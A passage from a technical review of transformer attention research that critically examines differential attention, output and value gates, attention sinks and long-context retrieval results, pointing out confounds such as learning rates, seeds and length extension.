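Ye and colleagues also point out that an ordinary transformer with twice as many heads could learn the subtraction by itself if the linear step that mixes the heads applied opposite weights to two heads' outputs. They think training rarely finds this solution because two sets of parameters would have to converge to exact opposites. If so, differential attention helps partly by making a useful computation easier to learn.

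Kong and colleagues give three explanations for the gains, none of which involves removing a sink. Negative weights let a head mark a token as irrelevant and subtract its content. For example, in sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something, their differential model gave a negative weight to the giver's name. The heads also duplicate each other less, and the learned $\lambda$ makes training smoother, an advantage that mostly disappears when $\lambda$ is fixed.

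Importance was spread more evenly across heads in the differential model than in the softmax model. Kong and colleagues showed that having fewer, wider heads doesn't reduce duplication in a softmax model, which rules out that simple explanation. The normalisation may play a part, because rescaling every head to the same size makes it hard for any head to remain inactive. This comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the subtraction.

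They then tried to bring these benefits to existing models. Their method, DEX, leaves the softmax maps as they are and changes the head's output $o_t$:

$$o'_t = o_t - \lambda\, W_D\, o_t$$

Here $W_D$ is a learned matrix. DEX applies this to half of the heads in each layer, by default those whose attention is most spread out, and increases $\lambda$ gradually from zero so as not to disrupt what the model already knows. It also retrains the matrices for keys, values and the mixing of heads. Kong and colleagues adapted Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 887 million tokens of text. These are their results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 benchmarks, with the average recalculated to leave out one of them:

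| | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average without WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 61.8 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| DEX | 64.2 | 64.3 |

DEX beats LoRA only because of WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and the two are practically equal without that benchmark. On WSC, DEX scored 63.5 per cent and LoRA scored 36.5. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to negative relevance, but the two scores add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no.

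There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that DEX transfers differential attention. DEX multiplies the head's output by a fixed matrix, and the model then multiplies the result by another matrix, so the two matrices could be merged into one. The adapted model can't compute anything that a fine-tuned softmax model couldn't, and its attention weights still can't be negative. DEX may still steer training towards a better solution, but its results are weak evidence that subtracting attention maps helps.

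DEX left the Llama model's ordinary softmax attention in place and raised its average accuracy on an eight-needle retrieval test from 66.9 to 78.3 per cent. The baseline was the original model, not one fine-tuned on the same data, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on inputs of 32,000 tokens.

### Sensitivity to adversarial changes

If subtraction removes noise, one might expect it to make a model more robust in general. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that it can do the opposite. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ describe how the main map and the subtracted map respond to a small change in the input, and let $\theta$ be the angle between these responses. The response of the difference then has the squared size

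$$\|g_1 - \lambda g_2\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|g_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta$$

Suppose both maps respond equally strongly to a disturbance and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Their difference then changes 0.2 times as much as a single map if they move in the same direction, and 1.8 times as much if they move in opposite directions. Subtraction therefore reduces the effect of disturbances that change both maps alike, but an attacker can look for ones that move them in opposite directions.

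Takahashi and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using attacks that alter pixels by tiny amounts. Models with a single layer of differential attention were easier to fool than matching softmax models. Attack success rose and then fell as the subtraction got stronger. When they changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, attacks succeeded 41 per cent of the time with $\lambda_{\text{init}}$ at 0.5, 85 per cent at 0.8 and 42 per cent at 0.95. The formula alone doesn't predict the fall above 0.8, which they suggest comes from subtracting too much.

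With more layers, differential models became more robust than softmax models to the smallest changes, perhaps because each layer cancels some of the disturbance left by the one before. When the changes were four times as large, attacks on both kinds of model usually succeeded. In larger pretrained models that match images to text, the differential version was more vulnerable than the softmax version on one dataset and about as vulnerable on another.

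None of these were language models, and optimising pixels to attack a model is very different from reordering the examples in a prompt. But the result shows that subtracting one attention map from another does not necessarily make a model less sensitive to its input.

### Variants that share or threshold the maps

Making the two maps similar by design may help them cancel common noise. In *Shared DIFF Transformer*, Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build the queries for both maps from one shared matrix plus a small correction for each map, and do the same for the keys. This roughly halves the parameters needed for queries and keys. The shared matrices should also make a sink more likely to appear in both maps and cancel, but they don't measure that. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss was 3.057, versus 3.062 for the original design.

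Threshold differential attention, the design by Huang and colleagues, replaces softmax in both maps. It scales all queries and keys to length one, so that each score $c_{t,s}$ lies between −1 and 1, and gives weight only to scores above a threshold that rises with the number of tokens:

$$w_{t,s} = \max\!\big(0,\,c^{(1)}_{t,s}-\tau_t\big)^2 - \lambda\max\!\big(0,\,c^{(2)}_{t,s}-\tau_t\big)^2, \qquad \tau_t = \beta\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big((t+1)/\kappa\big)}{d}}$$

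In their experiments, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are both 1. With 64-dimensional heads, the threshold is 0.46 at 1,000 tokens and 0.60 at 100,000. It rises because the highest score among irrelevant tokens tends to increase as their number grows. If irrelevant scores behave like random noise of limited size, the expected number of irrelevant tokens above the threshold in each map stays at or below one, however long the input is, which directly counters attention dilution.

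Over 99 per cent of the attention weights in the trained model were exactly zero. The first token's share of absolute weight stayed near or below an even share, while in the softmax model its excess over an even share grew sharply with sequence length. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, but thresholding could also explain it, because a map that can give every token zero weight doesn't need a sink. They report no sink measurements for their version with a single thresholded map.

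Their theory even gives a reason to doubt that this design cancels noise. They prove that, if the two maps' noise is independent, an irrelevant token almost never passes the threshold in both maps once the input is long. A token that passes only in the main map keeps its positive weight, and one that passes only in the subtracted map gets a negative weight, so nothing cancels in either case. In the trained model, the average correlation between the maps was only 0.12, so the threshold probably does most of the filtering.

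Subtracting a second thresholded map lowered the loss slightly, from 3.132 to 3.119, in models of 162 million parameters. Ordinary softmax attention had a loss of 3.120. The same table lists 3.194 for softmax-based differential attention, which would make it clearly worse than ordinary softmax. However, it lists exactly the same loss for another method, so one of the two entries may be a misprint.

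### Restoring a sum of one

The DINT Transformer does the opposite of most designs that try to remove the sink. Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DINT Transformer*, regard it as a flaw that differential weights don't sum to one, and they add a third term to correct it:

$$w_{t,s} = a^{(1)}_{t,s} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{t,s} + \lambda\, G_s$$

$G_s$ is the average weight that token $s$ receives in the main map across all positions. These averages sum to one, so the final weights sum to $1-\lambda+\lambda = 1$. DINT does restore the fixed total of ordinary softmax, although individual weights can still be negative. (As printed, the average includes later positions, which a model predicting the next token must not see. A running average up to the current position would also sum to one.)

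The added term is meant to strengthen tokens that matter to the whole text, such as the subject of a sentence. But the token with the highest average attention is often the sink. Suppose the averages in the earlier example are 0.60 for the sink, 0.05 for the answer and 0.35 for the other text. With $\lambda = 0.8$, DINT turns the weights (0.08, 0.21, −0.09) into (0.56, 0.25, 0.19), which restores nearly all of the sink's weight.

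Even so, Cang and colleagues report a loss of 3.055 for DINT, compared with 3.062 for the original differential design, and slightly better retrieval. The differences are small, and the losses they list for the original are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so they may not have retrained it. DINT also keeps the per-head normalisation, which changes how much the fixed total matters. If the results hold up, though, a differential model doesn't need the looser total to perform as well on these tests.

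DINT could also help show whether sinks require non-negative weights as well as a fixed total, which Gu and colleagues' experiments left open. Its weights sum to one but can be negative, so measuring the first token's share of attention in a trained DINT model, and in each of its maps, would help separate the effects of the two conditions. Cang and colleagues do not report this measurement.

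## What else changes when the attention rule changes

A model with a new attention rule usually differs from its baseline in other ways. It may have more parameters, an extra non-linear step or an extra normalisation layer, and it may train stably at a learning rate where the baseline can't. Any of these differences can make it a better model in general, and better models tend to do better on tests of context use, whether or not the attention sink is gone.

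### The output gate's gain with the sink still in place

Qiu and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown, because they trained many versions of one 15-billion-parameter model. Their per-dimension output gate lowers perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The last column shows what share of that reduction each change achieves.

| Change to the baseline | Parameters added | Perplexity | Share of the full gain |
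|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.026 | – |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 23% |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 28% |
| Normalisation of each head's output | almost none | 5.847 | 68% |
| Value gate, per dimension | 25 million | 5.820 | 78% |
| Output gate, shared across heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 85% |
| Output gate, per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 88% |
| Output gate, per dimension | 201 million | 5.761 | 100% |

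Little of the gain comes from the extra parameters. The per-head gate adds 1.6 million parameters and achieves 88 per cent of the gain, while extra query heads add 201 million and achieve 28 per cent.

Removing the sink doesn't explain most of the gain either. The shared gate and the value gate leave about 30 per cent of attention on the first token, down from 46.7 per cent in the baseline, yet they achieve 85 and 78 per cent of the full gate's gain. Weakening the sink could account for some of that, but the gate that can't fall below one half leaves the sink almost untouched and still achieves 48 per cent of the gain, with a perplexity of 5.900.

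Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to non-linearity. In an ordinary head, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs are two linear steps in a row, so they amount to a single, rather restricted linear map. A non-linear step between them removes that restriction. Their controls only partly support this explanation. Passing each head's output through a standard non-linear function, with no other change, lowered perplexity to 5.975, which is 19 per cent of the gain. Adding a linear function of the current hidden state to the output, with no new non-linearity, lowered it to 5.882, which is 54 per cent.

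The gate with constant multipliers reached 5.917, which is even stranger. Qiu and colleagues again credit non-linearity, although this gate doesn't let the model compute anything new. They report no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether chance explains the result.

Normalisation adds almost no parameters and gets two-thirds of the gain, but the result is hard to interpret because Qiu and colleagues don't report how strong the sink is in that model. Li and colleagues found that a similar rescaling greatly weakened the sink in small models, so the normalised model may have lost much of its sink too.

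The benchmark scores give slightly more support to the idea that the sink matters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the two gates that nearly eliminate the sink scored 55.3 and 54.4 per cent. The baseline scored 52.9, the shared gate 53.2 and the gate with a floor of one half 52.8. However, GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the per-head gate, which removes the sink, and the gate with a floor, which keeps it, both scored 60.05 per cent.

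### Learning rates that the baseline cannot tolerate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Larger steps can produce a better model, but they can also make training unstable. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 48-layer models of 1.7 billion parameters, in which they narrowed the feed-forward layers to make room for the gate's parameters. These are the perplexities:

| Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Baseline | Baseline with extra normalisation | Output gate |
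|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.421 | – | 7.288 |
| 400 billion | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.407 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | – | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion | 0.008 | diverged | – | 7.078 |

Training only at a learning rate of 0.008 for 400 billion tokens would have shown a large advantage for the gate, 1.87, but at 0.004 the advantage is 0.13. The extra normalisation, which rescales the output of every attention and feed-forward layer before the model adds it to the hidden state, greatly improves the baseline at the higher rate and cuts the gap there to 0.08.

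Qiu and colleagues mostly used settings optimised for the baseline, so poor baseline tuning probably doesn't explain much of their main results. The gate's tolerance of high learning rates is also useful in itself. In the longer training run, the higher rate slightly improved the gated model's perplexity, and in the shorter one it raised most benchmark scores but slightly worsened perplexity.

This tolerance may not come from losing the sink. Qiu and colleagues suggest that shrinking the massive activations makes rounding errors less harmful. They tried to get the same benefit by clipping each layer's output at 300 or at 100, but the ungated model still failed to converge properly at a learning rate of 0.008. So large activations in the hidden state are not the whole cause of the instability, and its link to the sink is weaker still.

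A fair comparison uses the best learning rate for each design. *GatedV* (2026), a paper on a value gate, reports results at four learning rates. At 0.0006, perplexity was 21.56 for the baseline and 21.01 for the gated model. At 0.0003, the best rate for both, it was 20.56 and 20.06. The gated model was still better after tuning, but halving the learning rate helped each model about twice as much as the gate did. Comparing the untuned baseline with the tuned gated model would have made the gate's benefit look three times as large.

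### Differential attention and its normalisation

In differential attention, the subtraction comes with a normalisation of each head's output. *Differential Transformer* tests the two separately in models of 1.4 billion parameters:

| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Softmax, 16 heads | 3.087 |
| Softmax, 8 wider heads | 3.088 |
| Softmax, 8 wider heads, with per-head normalisation | 3.086 |
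| Differential attention, with per-head normalisation | 3.062 |
| Differential attention, without per-head normalisation | 3.122 |

The paper attributes the gain to the subtraction, since neither the wider heads nor the normalisation improves a softmax model. It argues that the normalisation only keeps training stable, because the heads' outputs differ more in size after a subtraction.

That may be right, but the subtraction alone made the model 0.035 worse than the baseline. Only the combination helped, by 0.025, and that gain can't sensibly be divided between the two parts.

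The training settings could also explain the instability. All the models between 830 million and 2.8 billion parameters trained at the same learning rate, 0.00015, on only 10 billion tokens. According to an appendix, softmax settings carry over to differential attention because the gradients have a similar size. But the derivation includes the normalisation, so it doesn't apply to the version that did badly. It also shows at most that the settings are safe, not that they are the best for either design.

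The negligible effect of normalisation on softmax does not seem to be general either. In Qiu and colleagues' models, normalising each head's output lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell by about 0.030, which is more than the gain from differential attention. Their models trained on forty times as many tokens, at a much higher learning rate, and shared each set of keys and values among eight query heads. Any of these could explain why normalisation helped more in their models.

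The redesign, V2, works without the normalisation, so whether subtraction needs it depends on the rest of the design. The evidence for V2 has a different confound, which is training stability. Ye and colleagues trained at peak learning rates of 0.0006 to 0.001, and they mention that the softmax baseline becomes unstable at large rates, so some of V2's advantage in loss may reflect stability. They did rule out parameter count as the explanation, since a softmax model with 50% more heads, and so about as many parameters as V2, still had a higher loss, though they don't say by how much.

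### Random seeds and details of implementation

Many of these differences are small enough that chance matters. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), two versions of a model that should have trained identically, with the same random seed, ended 0.0015 apart in loss, which gives a lower limit on the noise. A new seed has a larger effect because it changes the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed. Yet *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeat runs are uncommon at this scale.

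This problem is older than the work on sinks. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Most of the changes that did help were either developed in the codebase used for the tests or fairly minor.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with newer designs, including several that weaken the sink. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens with identical settings. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

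| Attention rule | Average accuracy | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified softmax | 49.2% | +0.9 |
| Softmax with normalised queries and keys | 48.8% | +0.5 |
| The same, with a per-head output gate | 48.6% | +0.3 |
| Softmax baseline | 48.3% | – |
| Differential attention | 47.8% | −0.5 |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.2% | −16.1 |

Zhao and colleagues ran the baseline three times and conclude that a gain below about 0.5 points is within seed variance. After a correction for the number of designs tested, only rectified softmax clearly beat the baseline in this table. Differential attention scored below the baseline, but the difference was not significant after the correction. The right comparison for the output gate is the model with the same normalised queries and keys but no gate. That model scored slightly higher, so the gate shows no benefit here.

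Individual benchmark scores are noisier than their average. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, the average changed by 0.01 points, but accuracy on one benchmark, BoolQ, rose by 2.9.

The table also shows how much can hide behind a design's name. What Zhao and colleagues call softpick is

$$a'_{t,s} = \max\!\left(0,\; a_{t,s} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $a_{t,s}$ is the softmax weight and $n$ the number of keys. This is not Zuhri and colleagues' formula. It is almost exactly Elastic-Softmax with its learned number fixed at −1, so the best result in the table belongs to a different design from the one it is credited to.

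Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid attention also differs from the published version. They divide each sigmoid by the input length, 1,024, so no token can have a weight above 1/1,024. Ramapuram and colleagues put the length inside the sigmoid, where a high score can still bring a token's weight close to 1. A head that can give a word a weight of only about a thousandth will have difficulty copying it, and accuracy on the last-word test LAMBADA fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of normalisation across tokens. The division seems a likelier cause, because Ramapuram and colleagues' sigmoid model also lacks that normalisation and matched softmax at 7 billion parameters.

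Using the same recipe for every attention rule stops researchers from tuning only the one they prefer, but it favours softmax because these recipes were developed for softmax models. Zhao and colleagues' results are best read as showing the effect of putting a new rule into an existing set-up. The team used inputs of only 1,024 tokens and did not test long-context retrieval or measure sinks.

### Abstention and filtering

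Wang tried to separate abstention from filtering, two effects that a gate on the values can have. Filtering means shrinking a value vector whose content is mostly irrelevant to the head. A sink logit provides only abstention, so Wang measured filtering by how much a value gate adds to a model that already has a sink logit.

Wang tried two gates. The norm gate closes on short value vectors. The projection gate, the form that Bu and colleagues proposed, can also respond to a value vector's direction. The models had 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters, and each variant had three runs. Runs with the same seed saw the same text in the same order, so Wang compares each variant with the baseline that shares its seed. These are the average reductions in loss:

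| Parameters | Sink logit alone | Sink logit and projection gate | Filtering's share, projection gate | Filtering's share, norm gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 16% | none |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0133 | 49% | 28% |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0106 | 51% | 41% |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0193 | 46% | 45% |

The benefit of the sink logit shrinks as models grow from 10 to 124 million parameters, even though the logit absorbs more attention. Wang attributes this to larger baseline models getting better at abstaining through the first token, so a built-in way to abstain adds less. If this trend continues at larger sizes, removing the sink should affect the loss less in big models.

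The percentages for 350 million parameters are much less certain than they appear. The sink logit reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three pairs of runs, so one pair supplies most of the average. The projection gate's share is 90, 11 and 81 per cent when calculated separately for each pair. Filtering helped in all three pairs, but its share at this size is unknown.

The share of the improvement attributed to each change also depends on which is counted first. At 124 million parameters, the projection gate alone reduces the loss by 0.0091, and adding a sink logit reduces it by only another 0.0015. The gate therefore accounts for 86 per cent of the total reduction when it is counted first, compared with 51 per cent when the sink logit is counted first. On its own, the gate improved the loss more than the sink logit did, even though the gate leaves the first-token sink in place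 and the sink logit nearly eliminates it.

The two effects overlap because a value gate does two things at once:

$$\sum_{s} a_{t,s}\, g_s\, v_s = Z_t \sum_{s} \tilde a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s} a_{t,s}\, g_s, \qquad \tilde a_{t,s} = \frac{a_{t,s}\, g_s}{Z_t}$$

The norm gate shifts weight from tokens with closed gates to tokens with open ones, and it multiplies the head's whole output by $Z_t$, which is at most 1. Wang trained a version that could only shift weight. Its gates stayed almost fully open and it brought no measurable benefit, so the gate evidently needs to be able to shrink the output. Wang counts this shrinking as filtering because the values determine it, but some of it could equally be called abstention. Wang acknowledges that measuring the loss can't separate the two.

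Wang's tests with noise added to the shortest value vectors give a clearer view of how each mechanism works. At 124 million parameters, the results were:

| Variant | Attention on corrupted values | Rise in loss, moderate noise | Rise in loss, noise four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36% | 0.110 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 1.89 |
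| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 1.77 |

The sink logit again helps by keeping attention away from the corrupted values. The model with a norm gate attends to them more than the baseline does, but moderate noise does less than half as much damage to it because the gate shrinks what each head reads. The norm gate fails under strong noise, which makes short vectors long enough to open it. The projection gate works better under strong noise, but noise in the direction that opens it does far more damage.

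So a model can become more robust to irrelevant content without losing its sink. But these tests used only one trained model per variant, and the robustness did not show up on benchmarks. At 124 million parameters, every variant's LAMBADA accuracy was between 17.9 and 18.7 per cent, a spread within seed noise. The gates may also be simpler filters than their name suggests, since they mostly suppress punctuation and words like "the" and "and", and token identity explains about 80 per cent of the variation in their values.

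### Lower loss as an explanation for better scores

If a new design learns faster, it will be ahead on many tests after the same amount of training. According to the fitted curves in *Differential Transformer*, a differential model with 3 billion parameters reaches the same loss after 160 billion tokens as a softmax model after 251 billion. At equal training, then, the differential model resembles a softmax model that has read about 57 per cent more text. (Equal training is not quite equal cost, since the differential models processed 6 to 12 per cent fewer tokens per second in training.)

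*Differential Transformer* compares the differential and softmax models at equal numbers of training tokens. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss could show whether the design helps with context in particular. Those checkpoints would be the differential model at 160 billion tokens and the softmax model at 251 billion.

The paper splits the loss in its 1.4-billion-parameter models into two parts. The loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880 on tokens that complete a phrase already seen in the input, and from 3.272 to 3.247 on all other tokens. The fall on repeated phrases is proportionally larger (2.0 per cent compared with 0.8), which might reflect better use of context. But much of the improvement is on text that the model can't simply copy.

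Even models with the same loss can differ a good deal in how well they look things up, because loss is an average over all kinds of predictions. The sigmoid model that Zhao and colleagues trained had a loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Still, a general improvement should produce modest gains on many tests, so a very large gain on one kind of test would need a more specific explanation.

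### Why released models cannot settle it

Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rule. For instance, gpt-oss has sink logits and Llama models don't, but they also differ in training data, size, tokenizer, position encoding and later fine-tuning. gpt-oss also limits half of its layers to a short window, and Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in three-quarters of its layers. Nobody has released a copy of gpt-oss that differs only in the sink logits, or a copy of Qwen3-Next that differs only in the gate.

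*Differential Transformer* compares its architecture with both a released softmax model and a matched one. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 60.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a released softmax model trained on as many tokens, averaged 57.5. In the matched pair, trained on 350 billion tokens, the differential model averaged 56.2 and the softmax model 55.4, a gap of 0.8 points. Longer training might have widened the gap somewhat, but differences in data and settings are a more obvious reason for the 3.1-point gap with OpenLLaMA, which is nearly four times as large.

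The most useful releases for isolating the effect of the attention rule are matched pairs, such as Ramapuram and colleagues' softmax and sigmoid models with 7 billion parameters. Changing the rule in a finished model doesn't isolate its effect, because the other weights have adapted to the old rule. For example, deleting the sink logits from gpt-oss would mostly measure how much the model depends on them.

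## Retrieval from long contexts

Needle tests check directly whether a model can find a fact hidden in a long input. This fact, called the needle, is often the "magic number" of a city such as Tokyo. The number is random, so the model can't have learned it in training.

A harder version adds distractors, which are similar sentences about other cities, so the model must pick out the one about Tokyo. The benchmark *RULER* (2024) includes needle tests and three other categories of task: multi-hop tracing, such as following a chain of variable assignments; aggregation, or combining information from across the text; and question answering. A RULER score averages over all four categories, so a higher score may reflect something other than finding needles.

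### The output gate before and after length extension

Qiu and colleagues ran RULER on a model with output gates and an ungated baseline, both trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. They first extended both models' context to 32k tokens by changing the position encoding and training on another 80 billion tokens in inputs of that length, then to 128k using YaRN without further training.

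| Input length | Baseline, trained at 32k | Gate, trained at 32k | Baseline after YaRN | Gate after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8k | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16k | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32k | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64k | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128k | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the gated model scores 1 to 2 points higher on shorter inputs and only 0.27 points higher at 32k. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink may do no harm within a model's training length. After YaRN, the gated model leads by 35 points at 32k and 27 at 128k.

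YaRN changes how a model encodes position. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score depends on the difference between two tokens' angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, and in inputs longer than the training length, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows these pairs down to keep their angles within the training range, and leaves the fastest pairs nearly unchanged. The drawback is that the same distance produces a different score from the one the model learned, even in short inputs.

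That drawback accounts for most of the gap in the table. After the change to its position encoding, the baseline lost more than half its score at 32k, a length it had previously handled well. The gap narrowed on longer inputs. Between 32k and 128k, the gated model lost 14 points and the baseline lost 6, though the baseline had less left to lose. The gated model tolerates the change in position encoding much better, but that doesn't mean it is better at finding things in long texts.

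Qiu and colleagues suggest that the baseline relies on the sink to control how it distributes attention, and that this pattern can't adjust to YaRN without training. The gated model relies on its gates instead. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If an idle head has to put 98 per cent of its weight on the first token while 32,000 other tokens all score 0, the first token needs a score of 14.3. If YaRN lowers that score by 4, the first token's share drops to 47 per cent, and over half of the head's attention goes to irrelevant text. An output gate's formula doesn't include the distance between tokens, so the same change would affect it only indirectly.

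This is still a hypothesis, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. One could test it by measuring how much of the baseline's attention goes to the first token before and after YaRN, at the same input length.

The comparison also lacks an important control, a baseline trained further on 128k-token inputs. Qiu and colleagues trained both models on long inputs to reach 32k, where they performed almost equally, but relied on YaRN alone to reach 128k. If developers also trained at 128k and the models were again almost equal, the gate's benefit would be extending the context with less training. This would be useful, but it would not show that the sink makes a model trained at that length miss facts.

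A later paper, *Gated Sparse Attention* (Shen and Shen, 2026), appears to replicate the result. The method combines gates on the values and outputs with a component that selects about 2,000 tokens for each position to attend to. Shen and Shen report a RULER score of 62.2 at 128k, compared with 58.8 for gating alone, 36.8 for token selection alone and 31.7 for standard attention.

Shen and Shen's scores for standard and gated attention match Qiu and colleagues' at all six context lengths once rounded, although Shen and Shen describe a different training set and set-up. The sink mass and largest activation they report for these two designs also match those of Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models, even though Shen and Shen's models have 1.7 billion parameters. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree this closely, so these results can't count as a replication. It is also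 unclear whether the scores for the new design come from a comparable model, so its 3.4-point lead is hard to interpret.

### Differential attention among distractors

*Differential Transformer* reports a large gain without any length extension. The paper runs needle tests on its matched pair of 3-billion-parameter models, using inputs of 4,096 tokens, the length they were trained on:

| Needles in the text | Needles to retrieve | Softmax | Differential |
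|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Each combination of depth and length has 50 samples. Each figure averages five depths, or about 250 samples, so its standard error is at most about 3 points. The 30-point gap in the last row is far too large to be sampling noise in the test. But there is only one trained model of each kind, so the test can't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

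The first row suggests that the softmax model's errors come from distractors rather than from the sink. The model found a single needle every time in a text as long as those in the other rows, and failed only when the text also contained similar sentences. A sink reduces the weight of the right needle and the distractors in the same proportion, so it doesn't make them harder to tell apart. Subtraction can make them easier to tell apart, because it removes weight that both maps give to every sentence about a magic number and keeps the weight that only the main map gives to the right city. The test therefore fits the idea that differential attention removes noise, but it provides little evidence about sinks.

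The paper also extends both models' contexts to 64k tokens by training them on 1.5 billion more tokens and changing the rotary encoding. It then tests whether they can retrieve one of eight needles. The differential model's accuracy stays stable from 8k to 64k, while the softmax model's declines gradually. The gap is largest when the needle is in the first half of the text. With the needle a quarter of the way into a 64k input, the differential model is 76 points ahead. A score based on 50 samples has a standard error of up to 7 points, so sampling error does not explain this gap between the two models.

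But 1.5 billion tokens is less than 2 per cent of what Qiu and colleagues used to reach 32k. The softmax model may have needed more training to adapt to the new length, in which case the 64k test partly measures how quickly each design adapts. The 4k test doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

To explain these results, the paper measures how much attention falls on the answer and how much on irrelevant context. When the answer is at the end of the text, the softmax model's attention scores are 0.09 for the answer and 0.49 for the irrelevant context, while the differential model's are 0.40 and 0.01.

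The paper calls these scores normalised, but for differential attention the score depends heavily on the normalisation method. In the earlier example of a differential head whose weights sum to 0.20, the answer's score is 0.21 without normalisation, 0.55 as a share of total absolute weight, and 1.05 after dividing by the sum of the weights. None of these is directly comparable with a softmax weight.

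If the noise score is a sum of signed weights, it can also understate how much irrelevant tokens affect the head's output, because positive and negative weights cancel. For example, weights of 0.30 on some irrelevant tokens and −0.29 on others add up to 0.01, but the head still mixes their contents into its output unless their value vectors are nearly the same.

The attention scores don't show that the sink has shrunk either. If each model's scores sum to one, 42 per cent of the softmax model's attention and 59 per cent of the differential model's fell on neither the answer nor the noise. If that remainder includes the first token, the differential model could have the larger sink. This doesn't affect the accuracy results, but the attention scores support them less than the contrast between 0.09 and 0.40 suggests.

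### What goes wrong as the text grows

In July 2026 Gollapudi and colleagues examined a model's internals as its retrieval failed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, to search documents in its prompt. Each document has a random four-digit code, and the model answers a query with the relevant document's code. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

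In this design, tokens in a document attend only to that document, and position numbers restart at zero for each document. The query always has the same position, just after the longest possible document. No token ever has an unfamiliar position, however many documents there are, so length extension can't be the cause if retrieval fails.

Retrieval failed. The table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of web searches with matching passages. Recall is the percentage of 400 queries for which the model's first answer was right. The other columns describe layer 19, where the model starts to select the first digit of the code.

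| Documents | Recall | Relevant document's share of the layer's output | Attention on the relevant document in retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 0.91 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 0.74 | 0.478 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 0.19 | 0.102 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36 per cent, but almost none of what remained came from the relevant document. A second model, built on SmolLM2-360M, showed the same pattern, with the relevant document's share falling from 0.64 to 0.00. The problem also occurs beyond small models with unusual training. The score of Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no training for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 on the same test.

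Gollapudi and colleagues call this attention dilution, but the growing number of documents explains only part of it. In the retrieval heads, the odds of attention landing on the relevant document fell by a factor of about 2,800. A collection 20 times as large would lower the odds by a factor of 20 if the scores stayed the same. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a drop in the relevant document's scores relative to the others. Earlier layers may have caused this drop, because if they also attend mostly to the wrong documents, the query that reaches layer 19 carries less information about what to look for.

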